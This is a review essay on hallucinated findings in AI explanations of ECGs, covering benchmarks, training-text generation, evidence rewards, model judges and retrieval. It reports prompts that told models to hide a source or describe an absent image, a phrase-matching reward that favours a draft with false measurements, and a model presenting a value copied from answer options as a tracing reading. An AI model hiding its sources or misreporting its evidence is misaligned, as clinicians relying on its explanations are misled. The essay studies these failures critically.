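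The best-known evidence on false details comes from written cases without any ECGs. For *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 300 cases and put one fabricated detail in each. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their replies. (Medical Economics (2025), reporting on the version in the journal *Communications Medicine*, gives the top of the range as 83%.)

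Adding a caution to the prompt lowered the average rate at which models adopted the fabricated detail from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. A later paper by the same group, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 adopted the fabricated detail more often than GPT-4o without a caution (65% of runs) but less often with one (7.67%).

These results probably overstate how much a warning would help with ECGs. Every one of the 300 cases contained a fabrication, so a model that distrusted any unfamiliar term would get a perfect score. A model that knows the real blood tests can reject "serum neurostatin" without any patient data. ST elevation in V2 is an ordinary finding, so the model has to look at V2 to reject it. The general models in Oh and colleagues' exam did little better than chance at deciding whether a named finding was present, so a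 warning might make them doubt true findings as often as false ones.

A sentence in the prompt can also have unintended effects. Ahmed and colleagues told their models that all documents in the test were synthetic, mainly to stop them refusing. With one script that used purely verbal pressure, this lowered the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%. With a different script and the forged prescription attached, the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 89.4% to 99.6%, even though the prompt now said the document was synthetic.

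Asadi and colleagues favour a check outside the prompt. A controlling program sends the same question to a model with and without the image and compares the replies. If the replies hardly differ, the image probably had little effect on them. The researchers report that a system built this way for heart images stopped describing missing images altogether and kept its diagnostic accuracy, although its component models still made the mistake when used alone. The comparison is well suited to detecting failed uploads. It would be less useful when a model misreads a real ECG, because the two replies would then differ.

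### A false claim about a real waveform

None of these experiments quite tests what matters most for ECG explanations, which is whether a model checks the recording and disagrees when a clinician wrongly tells it, for example, that there is ST elevation in V2. Felizzi and colleagues call a false but checkable claim of this kind the sharper test, but leave it to future work because clinicians would have to validate a claim for each recording. An invented consensus, by contrast, gives the model a social reason to change its answer but nothing specific to look for.

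*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) introduces Multi-Med, a test of 1,000 questions about medical images, including 197 about ECGs. Of the ECG questions, 43 contain a false assumption in their wording and 31 state a false clinical claim outright. The rest are either ordinary questions or questions paired with the wrong kind of image. The results that follow are for all five types of image together.

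| Model | Ordinary questions | Wrong kind of image | False assumption | False claim stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Average of ten models | 51.3% | 64.8% | 45.9% | 15.8% |

The best models usually identified a false assumption but seldom rejected a false claim stated outright in the question. Cao and Peng suggest that explicit claims may override the evidence in the image. That would fit the ECG transcript in which the model reported tall R waves after being told that specialists favoured posterior infarction.

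Cao and Peng do not report ECG scores by question type, so there is no separate result for the 31 false claims about ECGs. Overall, ECGs were harder than the other images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.5% on ECGs, compared with about 75% expected from its overall accuracy on each type of question. GPT-4o scored 62.4%, also about 11 points below its expected score. The shortfall could come from false claims, ordinary questions or both. Most of the ten models were old or small, and GPT-4o was the only commercial one.

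A full version of the test would make equal numbers of true and false claims about the same leads, so that a model could not score well by always agreeing or always disagreeing. It would also repeat the claims with a blank image. A model that reads the ECG should accept the true claims and reject the false ones when it has the recording, and decline to judge any of them when the image is blank. Some of the false claims could come from the reversed versions of cardiologists' notes that Xu and colleagues used to test their checker, once a cardiologist had confirmed that each statement is false.

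## Training on measured features and rewarding cited evidence: GEM and ECG-R1

Some of these failures may originate in the text used to train ECG models to write explanations. Hospital reports are often only a few words long, and cardiologists rarely have time to write detailed explanations for tens of thousands of ECGs. Developers therefore use a general language model to write the explanations, then train the ECG model to imitate them. Over three successive ECG models, PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1, developers gave the general model more evidence and stricter instructions.

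### How imitation can teach unsupported findings

PULSE (2024) learned from about 1.16 million conversations about ECG images. According to *GEM* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the training answers mainly from patients' written reports, so it had little information about the waves it described. One training answer printed in the paper, about the heart's electrical axis, gives the correct option, left axis deviation. But it explains that the QRS complex points mostly down in lead I and up in lead II, which is the reverse of the criterion.

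In this kind of training, the model adjusts itself to reduce a loss:

L = −Σ log P(yⱼ | ECG, question, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where yⱼ is the j-th word of the target answer. The loss falls as the model gives each word of that answer a higher probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true.

Suppose the writer adds "with reciprocal ST depression in I and aVL" to 80% of its explanations of inferior infarction, without knowing which patients have it. The loss is then lowest when the ECG model gives the phrase a probability of 0.8 for every patient with an inferior infarction, and leads I and aVL don't help it predict the phrase. The waves do help it predict the diagnosis, which came from the recording. A model trained this way can therefore learn to diagnose from the ECG but fill its explanations with findings that usually accompany the diagnosis in the training text, without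 checking the recording for them.

Developers can do something about this cause of hallucinated findings, but it can't be the only one, since general chatbots that never trained on PULSE's answers make similar mistakes.

### GEM: measurements for the writer

Lan and colleagues ran a fixed measurement program, FeatureDB, on each recording. For every lead it produces 14 lists with one value per heartbeat, covering the heart rate, two RR intervals, the height and duration of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, the PR, QT and QTc intervals, and the duration and form of the ST segment. Twelve leads give 168 lists, or about 1,680 values for a recording with ten beats. GPT-4o received the lists, the patient's report and advice on what to look for in each lead, and wrote about 30,000 explanations of recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

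GPT-4o could now cite a PR interval that a program had measured, but its task was to find support for a diagnosis it already had. Under its prompt, it had to trust the report even if the measurements showed an abnormality that the report did not mention. It also had to hide that it had seen a report and present the measurements as its own.

In one case, the whole report was "Atrial fibrillation". GPT-4o's explanation added that the tracing showed nothing significant enough to suggest infarction or ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle). A cardiologist who reviewed the case suspected ischaemia in the chest leads. GPT-4o had probably assumed that conditions the report didn't mention were absent.

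A cited measurement may also be irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. GPT-4o's explanation of a right bundle branch block cited a QRS height of 2.463 mV in lead I as a possible sign of normal conduction, but the height of a QRS complex does not show how long conduction took.

Lan and colleagues trained GEM on the new explanations combined with all of PULSE's conversations, which they had criticised. The new explanations made up only about 2.5% of the total.

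### ECG-R1: thresholds and a fixed reading order

*ECG-R1* keeps the 14 lists per lead but changes the instructions for writing the explanations. The new instructions use thresholds and a reading order from a chapter of a 2015 textbook, *ECG from Basics to Essentials*, arranged in five phases.

| Phase | One of the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Recording quality, heart rate and rhythm | A completely irregular rhythm without P waves is atrial fibrillation. |
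| Conduction, axis and intervals | A PR interval above 200 ms is prolonged. |
| Chamber size and voltage | An S wave in V1 plus an R wave in V6 above 35 mm indicates left ventricular hypertrophy. |
| Ischaemia, infarction and conditions that resemble them | ST elevation counts from 1 mm in the limb leads and 2 mm in the chest leads. |
| Electrolytes and QT interval | A QTc of up to 440 ms is normal. |

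The sixth step is the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a general-purpose language model, wrote 30,000 explanations in this format. It had to support the correct diagnosis and rule out alternatives.

Written thresholds should prevent errors like the reversed axis criterion, but the explanations can be no better than the thresholds. The prompt gives one QTc limit for everyone, so a man with a QTc of 445 ms has a long QT interval by this rule but a normal one by the American limit for men.

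ECG-R1's developers trained the same model on GEM's 30,000 explanations and then on their own explanations of the same ECGs. With the new text, diagnostic accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, and a score for citing ECG features rose from 66.2 to 79.9 out of 100. This is good evidence that the choice of training text matters, but weaker evidence for the textbook protocol, because GPT-4o wrote the old explanations, while DeepSeek wrote the new ones and also did the grading.

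DeepSeek did not receive the tracings either. Its prompt describes the ECG image as a placeholder and includes instructions to assume that the image is fully available and never mention that it is missing. DeepSeek therefore had to describe an absent image, which is the failure that the blank-image tests were designed to expose.

The measurements leave less for DeepSeek to invent, since it could take heart rates and intervals from the 14 lists. But the prompt also asks about the shape of the QRS complex in V1, Q waves and the quality of the recording, and none of the lists covers Q waves or double-peaked complexes. If the report named right bundle branch block, DeepSeek could add the double peak in V1 from general knowledge of the condition. The prompt also forbids invented details, which is hard to reconcile with a template that requires comments on things DeepSeek had no data about.

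### What ECG-R1 writes about new patients

FeatureDB's lists helped produce the training text, but ECG-R1 does not receive them when it reads a new ECG. It gets the image, the signal or both, and has to produce the numbers itself.

The ECG-R1 paper shows four of the model's explanations beside GEM's, and some of ECG-R1's are clearly better. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, GEM reported a fast but normally generated rhythm with early beats, while ECG-R1 noted that there were no P waves and correctly identified atrial fibrillation.

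The intervals ECG-R1 gives are less convincing. Three of the four patients had a measurable PR interval, and for two of them ECG-R1 gave a PR interval of about 160 ms and a QTc of about 440 ms. One of those two had a prolonged QT interval according to the patient's report, but ECG-R1 described it as normal. Two matching values could be a coincidence, but general chatbots also gave 160 ms for patients who had a different PR interval or none. The developers acknowledge that the model still has difficulty estimating QT and QTc, and attribute this to uneven numerical examples in the training text.

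Three of the four explanations also open with the same sentence about good technical quality, standard paper speed and upright P waves in lead I. The sentence may be true of all three patients, but a model that had learned the template would also write it.

Repeated wording also makes another reported result harder to interpret. During training, the developers removed either the picture or the signal from half of the examples so that the model could work with only one. With the signal alone, its diagnostic accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 36.8% for a version without this training. They also compared the explanations each model wrote from the picture alone with those it wrote from the signal alone, using BLEU-4, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. ECG-R1 scored 0.69 and GEM 0.33. Some of that agreement may come from reading the same waves in both forms, but stock sentences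 would also raise the score.

### A reward for matching phrases

After the imitation stage, ECG-R1 adds reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations of the same ECG, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This stage uses 3,948 of the paper's examples, with up to ten for each of the 500 most common reports.

Many such formulas score only the format and the final answer, so the reasoning can contain anything. To reward evidence as well, DeepSeek went through the explanations it had written for training and copied up to three short phrases from each of the six steps. A program then looks for the same phrases in ECG-R1's text. The reward for step k is

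rₖ = (expected phrases found in step k) / (phrases expected in step k).

The evidence reward is the average over the six steps, and the total reward is

R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ × R_evidence.

R_format is 1 if the explanation contains a reasoning section and 0 if it doesn't. R_accuracy is the number of diagnoses that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. The developers set λ to 1, so the highest possible total is 3.

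The invented 58-year-old from the first section, whose PR interval is 224 ms, shows how this can go wrong. Draft A in the table is accurate, but draft B gives the wrong PR interval and QTc and reports an ST elevation that he doesn't have.

| Step | Expected phrases | Draft A | Score | Draft B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "sinus rhythm" | "Sinus rhythm at 75 beats per minute." | 1/1 | "Sinus rhythm at 75 beats per minute." | 1/1 |
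| 2 | "prolonged PR interval", "first-degree AV block" | "The PR interval is 224 ms, so this is first-degree AV block." | 1/2 | "A prolonged PR interval of 290 ms indicates first-degree AV block." | 2/2 |
| 3 | "no ventricular hypertrophy" | "The voltage sum is 2.7 mV, below the limit." | 0/1 | "There is no ventricular hypertrophy." | 1/1 |
| 4 | "no ST elevation" | "The ST segment in V2 is almost level." | 0/1 | "There is no ST elevation in lead II, but V2 shows ST elevation." | 1/1 |
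| 5 | "normal QTc" | "At 425 ms he has a normal QTc." | 1/1 | "He has a normal QTc of 390 ms." | 1/1 |
| 6 | "first-degree AV block" | "The diagnosis is first-degree AV block." | 1/1 | "The diagnosis is first-degree AV block." | 1/1 |

Draft A's evidence reward is 3.5/6, or about 0.58, and draft B's is 1. Both have the right format and diagnosis, so the totals are 2.58 and 3.00. If these were the only two drafts, training would make draft B more likely and draft A less likely.

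The program compares two texts without using the ECG signal. It also counts only expected phrases, so it doesn't penalize extra false claims.

I chose the drafts to make the fault visible, and it is probably milder in practice. By this stage ECG-R1 already writes much like DeepSeek, so its true statements will often contain the expected words. The reference text drew on real measurements, and a model that omits the long PR interval rightly loses reward. Still, the developers had FeatureDB's lists for the same recordings, so a deterministic check could have compared 290 ms with the measured 224 ms and withheld the reward.

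Reinforcement learning added little overall. The score for citing features rose from 79.9 after imitation to 80.6. Without the evidence reward, the score fell to 78.5 and the explanations became shorter during training. The evidence reward seems to have helped mainly by stopping the model from leaving out its reasons once its diagnoses were earning reward.

### A judge that never sees the ECG

These scores come from DeepSeek, a language model, which compared each explanation of 2,381 MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings with a reference interpretation. DeepSeek had also written ECG-R1's training text and chosen the phrases for the reward. If it gets an ECG criterion wrong, the same mistake could affect the training text, the reward and the scores.

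The developers also had GLM-5, a language model from another company, grade the explanations with the same instructions. The feature score below runs from 0 to 100. The lead score adds up points for correctly described leads, so it has no fixed maximum.

| Model | Features cited, DeepSeek | Features cited, GLM-5 | Lead evidence, DeepSeek | Lead evidence, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 | 1.92 | 1.64 |
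| PULSE | 41.6 | 49.4 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GEM | 65.3 | 74.2 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| ECG-R1, imitation only | 79.9 | 86.7 | 5.53 | 4.53 |
| ECG-R1, with reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 87.0 | 5.81 | 4.66 |

GLM-5 also scores ECG-R1 higher than GEM for citing features. The gap is 12.7 points, compared with 15.2 when DeepSeek is the judge, so any bias DeepSeek has towards its own style can explain only a small part of its result. On lead evidence, GLM-5 scores GEM slightly higher. The gain in feature score from reinforcement learning falls from 0.65 points with DeepSeek to 0.22 with GLM-5, which is too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

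GEM was likewise evaluated by the model that wrote its training text, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores put GEM about 25 points ahead of PULSE on citing features. When DeepSeek and GLM-5 were later used as judges, the gaps were about 24 and 25 points, so there is no sign that GPT-4o's scoring favoured GEM on this measure.

The larger problem is that ECG-R1's score of 80.6 is not the percentage of its stated findings that are true. Under the scoring instructions, an explanation earns 80 if it explicitly cites ECG findings and links them to the diagnosis, 50 if it cites some but incompletely, and 0 if it mentions no specific waveform. An explanation that cites an invented PR interval and links it to AV block could therefore earn 80 unless the reference contradicts it.

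A judge with two texts can check whether the model reached the reference diagnosis, whether it gave specific reasons, and whether those reasons fit together. It can also catch some false findings. For the patient with the long QT interval, it could detect that ECG-R1 disagreed with the report. If the QT interval had not been in the report, however, the judge could not have distinguished a false value of 440 ms from a true one.

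Even diagnostic accuracy depends on how the judge divides up an answer, because the score is the share of listed items that earn any credit. In an example from the ECG-R1 paper, GPT-4o, acting as judge, praised an explanation for identifying a slow heart rate and an old infarction, and noted only that the support for a third diagnosis was weak. DeepSeek split the same explanation into six items and gave at least some credit to four, for a score of 67%. The other two were diagnoses missing from the reference. DeepSeek's stricter reading is better suited to finding unsupported diagnoses.

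Four cardiologists also reviewed 100 of the cases. They rated the medical accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 5, where 4 means mostly accurate and 5 means completely accurate.

| Model | Mean accuracy rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.83 |
| GEM | 3.89 |
| PULSE | 3.97 |
| ECG-R1 | 4.34 |

This is better evidence than the judges' scores, and it supports the same conclusion. PULSE ranked above GEM, but the developers suggest that it made fewer factual errors because it wrote less, and the cardiologists rated it well below GEM for completeness. Brevity does not explain ECG-R1's lead, because its explanations are long.

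A rating for a whole explanation cannot show how many of its findings are false. Reviewers could also have recognised ECG-R1 by its six numbered steps, even with the names removed. A claim-by-claim check against the signal, like the one Xu and colleagues built, would measure false findings more directly. The nearest existing result is ECG-R1's 6.4% completion rate in Oh and colleagues' exam, which suggests that a model can write a well-organised explanation while reading individual waves poorly.

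### Changing the waveform first: ECG-RSI

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach to the same problem. Their framework, ECG-RSI, edits an ECG until it shows a chosen finding, measures it again, and only then generates a question and an explanation. The text is therefore based on a feature deliberately added to the signal.

In one example the chosen finding was a PR interval of 300 ms. The program copied the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and stretched the flat section between the P wave and the QRS complex. It shortened the flat section before the next P wave to keep the heart rate the same. The new PR interval measured 298 ms.

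Two checks follow each edit. If f(S) is a measurement of the original signal, f(S′) the same measurement after editing and Δ the requested change, the target error is

|(f(S′) − f(S)) − Δ|.

For instance, if the original PR interval were 160 ms, the requested change would be 140 ms, the achieved change would be 138 ms and the error would be 2 ms. The second check measures how far other features, such as the QRS duration, have changed. Both errors must stay within set limits.

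A language model then audits the question by solving it independently and checking that only one answer is correct, that the wording does not give the answer away, and that evidence supports each observation in the explanation. The first 10,000 accepted questions came from 16,193 candidates.

Across 10,000 edited recordings, the PR interval missed its target by an average of 7.7 ms. But the same type of automatic measurement both guides and checks the edits, so a consistent error in locating the start of P waves could go unnoticed. Two physicians who reviewed 240 examples judged the edits less favorably, with average ratings of 0.82 out of 1 for reaching the target and 0.79 for leaving other features unchanged.

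The answers were rated at 0.88 and the support for the explanations at 0.76. Explanations scored lower than answers for all six kinds of edit, even though the developers controlled the waveform and audited every example.

The edited recordings seem useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same model on different sets of 10,000 additional questions and compared their average scores on seven ECG tests. Ordinary questions raised the average by 0.9 points, and a mixture that included edited recordings raised it by 2.3. Choosing the mixture according to the model's current errors raised it by 3.0.

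The size of the total improvement is less certain. Over three rounds the average rose from 30.2 to 46.6, with gains of 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, but a separate set of three training runs that started from the same 30.2 averaged only 37.8 after the third round. The comparison with ECG-R1 is also unsettled, because ECG-RSI's final score of 66.2% on the G12EC test lies between the two conflicting scores published for ECG-R1.

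All seven tests grade answers or diagnostic labels, so none measures whether the trained model explains itself more truthfully. A published response to the PR question shows how a correct answer can come with an untruthful explanation. Qwen3.8, a general model, had to choose between four sets of measurements. In its reasoning, it first estimated the PR interval at 337 ms, then called its own pixel readings unreliable and guessed that the question's creators intended the option with 298 ms. Wang and colleagues point out that it adjusted its estimates to the options. Its final explanation presents a prolonged PR interval of 298 ms as a reading of the tracing. A check against the signal would pass this finding because it is true and the value matches the measurement, even though Qwen3.8 took the number from the answer options.

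## Retrieving textbook passages and similar recordings: ECG-Chat and later systems

Retrieval augmentation is an alternative to retraining a model. For ECGs, the retrieved text can be medical knowledge, such as a textbook's criteria for bundle branch block, or the reports of other patients whose ECGs look similar. Neither source describes the patient whose ECG is being explained.

### Searching the textbooks

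A knowledge search compares text with text. A program splits the textbooks into passages, finds those whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from the question and the passages.

This search does not use the waveform, so a person or program must first describe the ECG in words. If a model misreads atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm, the search will return accurate passages about normal rhythm instead of atrial fibrillation.

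*ECG-Chat* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind. It uses GraphRAG, a Microsoft tool, to turn seven cardiology books into a graph of medical concepts and the relations between them. GraphRAG groups related topics, then fetches and summarises the parts of the graph relevant to each question.

They tested the graph on 123 written questions generated by GPT-4o. With the graph, the faithfulness score rose from 39.9 to 76.6 out of 100. Faithfulness is normally the share of an answer's statements that follow from the retrieved text, so it measures agreement with the books and not with any patient's ECG. The paper doesn't explain what text the answers had to agree with when the graph wasn't used. Without the graph, automatic prompt tuning raised faithfulness to 71.6, almost as much as the graph did.

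Reports on real ECGs improved because a classifier read the encoded signal and added its most likely labels to the prompt, for example "Left bundle branch block is present". On PTB-XL, the F1 score for disease labels, which penalises both missed and false labels, rose from 1.8 to 22.3 out of 100. Zhao and colleagues report serious hallucinations without the classifier. They did not test whether the graph removed false findings from these reports. In one published example, ECG-Chat reported a normal sinus rhythm for a patient whose reference report gave atrial fibrillation or flutter.

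### Retrieval against fine-tuning

*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) compared retrieval with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on specialised text), using the same ECG literature for both. Its models are unrelated to the 2026 model of the same name. The retrieval system found the 20 closest passages, and a second model reranked them and kept five.

| Model | Correct on 534 expert-checked multiple-choice questions | Shared wording with the reference answers (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) |
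|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval | 85.0% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.5% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieval | 86.5% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 0.38 |

The 70B model with retrieval had the lowest score for shared wording, but a cardiologist who graded its answers to ten factual questions judged nine correct and one incomplete. Shared wording is therefore a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

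Retrieval also worked better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions. On a set of 40 harder questions, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the models they started from, while the 8B model with retrieval matched the plain 70B model.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well both methods work. A language model wrote the questions from the same documents that the system searched, so those documents usually contained the answer. None of the questions included a patient's ECG.

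### A correct passage applied to the wrong patient

The invented 58-year-old from the first section has an S wave in V1 and an R wave in V5 that add up to 2.7 mV, or 27 mm on paper. Suppose a clinician asks whether he has left ventricular hypertrophy. The search returns an accurate passage on the Sokolow–Lyon criterion, and the model writes, "The S wave in V1 plus the R wave in V5 exceeds 35 mm, which suggests left ventricular hypertrophy."

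The retrieved passage supplies only the threshold of 35, so the model still has to get the patient's value of 27 from the tracing. If it cannot measure the waves, it has no value to compare with the threshold.

Retrieval could make this error harder to catch. A reader who looks up the cited passage will find that the model quoted it correctly, and may not measure the waves. Adding the measured 27 mm to the prompt would help more than retrieving a better passage. Irankhah and colleagues supplied measurements along with the criteria and ran a controlled test of retrieval's side effects.

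### Borrowing the report of a similar ECG

A search for similar recordings compares the new ECG signal with stored ones. An encoder converts every stored ECG into a vector, and the database keeps each vector with its report. The program encodes the new ECG, finds the nearest stored vectors and fetches their reports. A language model can use these reports as context, or the system can output the report of the nearest match.

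*Electrocardiogram Report Generation and Question Answering via Retrieval-Augmented Self-Supervised Modeling* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler system, ECG-ReGen. It finds the recording most similar to the new patient's and reuses that recording's report, which a language model can then polish. On PTB-XL, ECG-ReGen scored 0.700 on BLEU-4, which measures shared wording, against 0.196 for the best alternative tested. On MIMIC-IV-ECG it scored 0.182 against 0.091.

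A high average BLEU-4 score can hide false findings, because the metric counts the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that a text shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "sinus rhythm, first degree AV block, no ST depression in V5 and V6", and the borrowed report is the same without the word "no". Ignoring punctuation, the borrowed report scores 0.77, although it wrongly reports ST depression.

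ECG-ReGen answers questions by giving a language model the reports and diagnoses of the three nearest neighbours, but not the patient's own ECG. It got 72% to 73% of yes/no questions right, compared with 67.7% for always giving the most common answer. The prompt specified an answer without an explanation, so there was no rationale to check. The 2026 *ECG-LLM* deliberately omits retrieval because retrieval can shift the interpretation from the language model to an outside module.

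### The first open pipeline

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Electrocardiogram-Language Models*, Song, Han and colleagues (2025) released the first open-source pipeline that gives the model both the patient's ECG and the report from a similar ECG. It searches using the signal and measured features such as heart rate, QRS duration and ST deviation. It then puts the closest report in the prompt of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, along with the patient's ECG converted into symbols.

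| Test set | BLEU-4 (out of 100), without and with retrieval | Accuracy, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-Chat's conversations | 22.9 → 38.1 | 9.7% → 18.3% |
| ECG-QA, PTB-XL recordings | 21.1 → 21.5 | 37.0% → 38.3% |
| ECG-QA, MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings | 15.5 → 49.1 | 27.2% → 57.8% |

The gain was very large on MIMIC-IV-ECG and very small on PTB-XL. One possible reason is that MIMIC-IV-ECG has about five recordings per patient, while most patients in PTB-XL have one. The nearest neighbour there could be a recording of the same patient from another day, or even the other half of the same recording, because Song and colleagues cut the signals into five-second pieces. They used a separate test set but do not say whether the database excluded such matches. If it didn't, part of the gain came from finding the patient's own report, which would not be possible for a new patient.

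They also varied the design, using ECG-Chat's conversations.

| Use of retrieved reports | BLEU-4 (out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 22.9 | 9.7% |
| In training only | 20.1 | 7.2% |
| When answering only | 32.3 | 15.0% |
| In training and when answering | 38.1 | 18.3% |
| In both, with dashes in place of the reports | 23.5 | 8.2% |

A model trained with reports from similar recordings but tested without them did worse than one that never had any, probably because it had learned to depend on them. Retrieving ten reports instead of one lowered accuracy slightly, from 18.3% to 17.2%. Moving the report from the system instructions to the user's question made no real difference.

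Song and colleagues describe the dashes as noise and conclude that accurate retrieval matters. But the dashes only show what happens when a report is missing, and they contain no findings to copy. A fluent report that describes someone else's abnormality is more dangerous.

### CardioRAG: more cases found and more false alarms

*CardioRAG* (Shen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) combines similar cases with ECG measurements to screen for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart's conduction system. A program checks the ECG for right bundle branch block and for a block in one division of the left branch. It also measures heart rate and RMSSD, which reflects how much the time between heartbeats varies from one beat to the next. A small language model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, receives these results as text, along with the features and diagnoses of up to 16 similar patients.

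The test had 49 infected patients and 50 controls after one case failed to produce a usable answer. The published accuracy and recall (the share of infected patients found) imply these counts:

| Set-up | Infected patients found (of 49) | False alarms (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, no retrieval | 24 | 20 |
| Detailed prompt, eight similar cases | 42 | 40 |
| Shorter prompt, eight similar cases | 43 | 35 |
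| Always "positive" | 49 | 50 |

In the study by Shen and colleagues, retrieval mostly made the model more likely to answer "positive". With the prompt held fixed, adding retrieval identified 18 more infected patients but also raised 20 more false alarms. The paper concludes that retrieval effectively improved diagnosis because recall rose from 49% to 86%, but the best F1 score in the study was 0.68, and always answering "positive" would score 0.66. High recall is useful in screening, where a blood test follows, but using the detailed prompt with retrieval would send 82 of the 99 people for that test.

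The paper prints one rationale, which cites a low RMSSD "in Lead V6". The program had measured it in V5 and had not used V6, so the model named the wrong lead, though the value of 7.8 ms may well be right.

None of these five evaluations counted unsupported claims about patients' ECGs.

| System | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|
| ECG-Chat | Agreement with retrieved text on written questions; diagnostic labels and shared wording in ECG reports |
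| ECG-LLM (2025) | Answer accuracy, shared wording, and grades from a model judge and a cardiologist, all on written questions |
| ECG-ReGen | Shared wording and answer accuracy |
| Song and colleagues' pipeline | Shared wording and answer accuracy |
| CardioRAG | Accuracy, recall and F1 |

*Exploring RAG-driven Multimodal LLMs for Explainable ECG Interpretation* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined individual outputs from a similar pipeline. It found hallucinations and retrieved recordings that did not match the ECG being interpreted, even though the best model scored 0.94 (where 0.5 is guessing) at sorting ECGs into five classes.

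### How a neighbour's ST depression reaches the wrong report

Another invented patient is a woman whose ST segments are level in every lead. A program compares her ECG with stored recordings on 100 features, each rescaled so that a typical difference between two patients is 1. For each recording, it adds up the squared differences, then picks the recording with the smallest total.

| Stored recording | Difference from the patient | Total |
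|---|---|---|
| A, with ST depression in V5 and V6 | 0.1 on 98 features and 1.5 on the ST levels in V5 and V6 | 98 × 0.1² + 2 × 1.5² = 5.48 |
| B, with level ST segments | 0.3 on all 100 features | 100 × 0.3² = 9.00 |

Recording A ranks first because it closely matches hers on everything except the two features that matter. Its report reads "Sinus rhythm. ST depression in V5 and V6." ECG-ReGen would output that report as hers. A language model with the report in its prompt might also repeat the finding, and she could then be tested for poor blood supply to the heart.

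Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured this kind of copying on 100 chest X-rays. They gave LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, the reports of the three most similar X-rays. The F1 score for its findings doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. But 76 of the 100 new reports contained a finding that appeared in one of the retrieved reports and not in the patient's own reference report, compared with about 18 expected from chance overlap.

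Much of the text was copied directly. In 95% of the reports, at least eight consecutive words came from a neighbour's report and did not appear in the reference. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", came from another patient's history.

Using only the closest matches would not have solved the problem, because the most similar quarter of matches produced as many false findings as the least similar quarter. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled abnormality, the system retrieved at least one abnormal neighbour. Idoko and colleagues suggest that the embeddings mainly capture anatomy and the way the image was taken. In a simulation, keeping only neighbours whose abnormalities overlapped with the patient's removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text without losing useful ones. That simulation used the patient's true labels, which a real system wouldn't have.

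The X-ray experiment shows that diagnostic scores and false findings can rise together, so Song and colleagues' gains do not show that their model produced fewer false findings. ECG vectors may still separate disease better than the X-ray embeddings did, and a newer model may copy less.

### Missing knowledge and misread waves

Retrieval helps most when a model lacks a fact. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 cardiology exam questions, with and without passages from 123 guidelines and textbooks. Every model improved with the passages, and the weakest improved most. Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 percentage points, while DeepSeek R1, which already scored 86.9%, gained only 1.2. The test excluded questions with images.

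Current general models already know most of the common ECG criteria. In Oh and colleagues' exam, Gemini-3-Flash almost always chose the right criterion but did little better than chance at deciding whether the finding was present. A textbook passage can help a model choose the criterion, but to decide whether the finding is present, the model needs a better reading of the signal or a measurement from another program. A better search method, such as *CARE-ECG* (2026), which uses inferred causes to guide retrieval, may find more relevant text, but the text still has to match the patient's ECG.

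The same limit applies when a system uses retrieved text to check a draft. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 written questions and a smaller model check each claim against passages from European guidelines. They then audited all 606 flagged claims by hand, a total that includes repeats across runs and search settings. Only 284 were real errors, mostly shifted thresholds or recommendations of the wrong strength. Another 235 were correct. They also estimated from a blind review of a sample that about 450 wrong claims had passed the check, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

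Those are errors of medical knowledge, which a guideline can correct. Claims about the individual patient most need checking in an ECG explanation, but the system automatically marked them as unverifiable because no guideline contains that patient's data.

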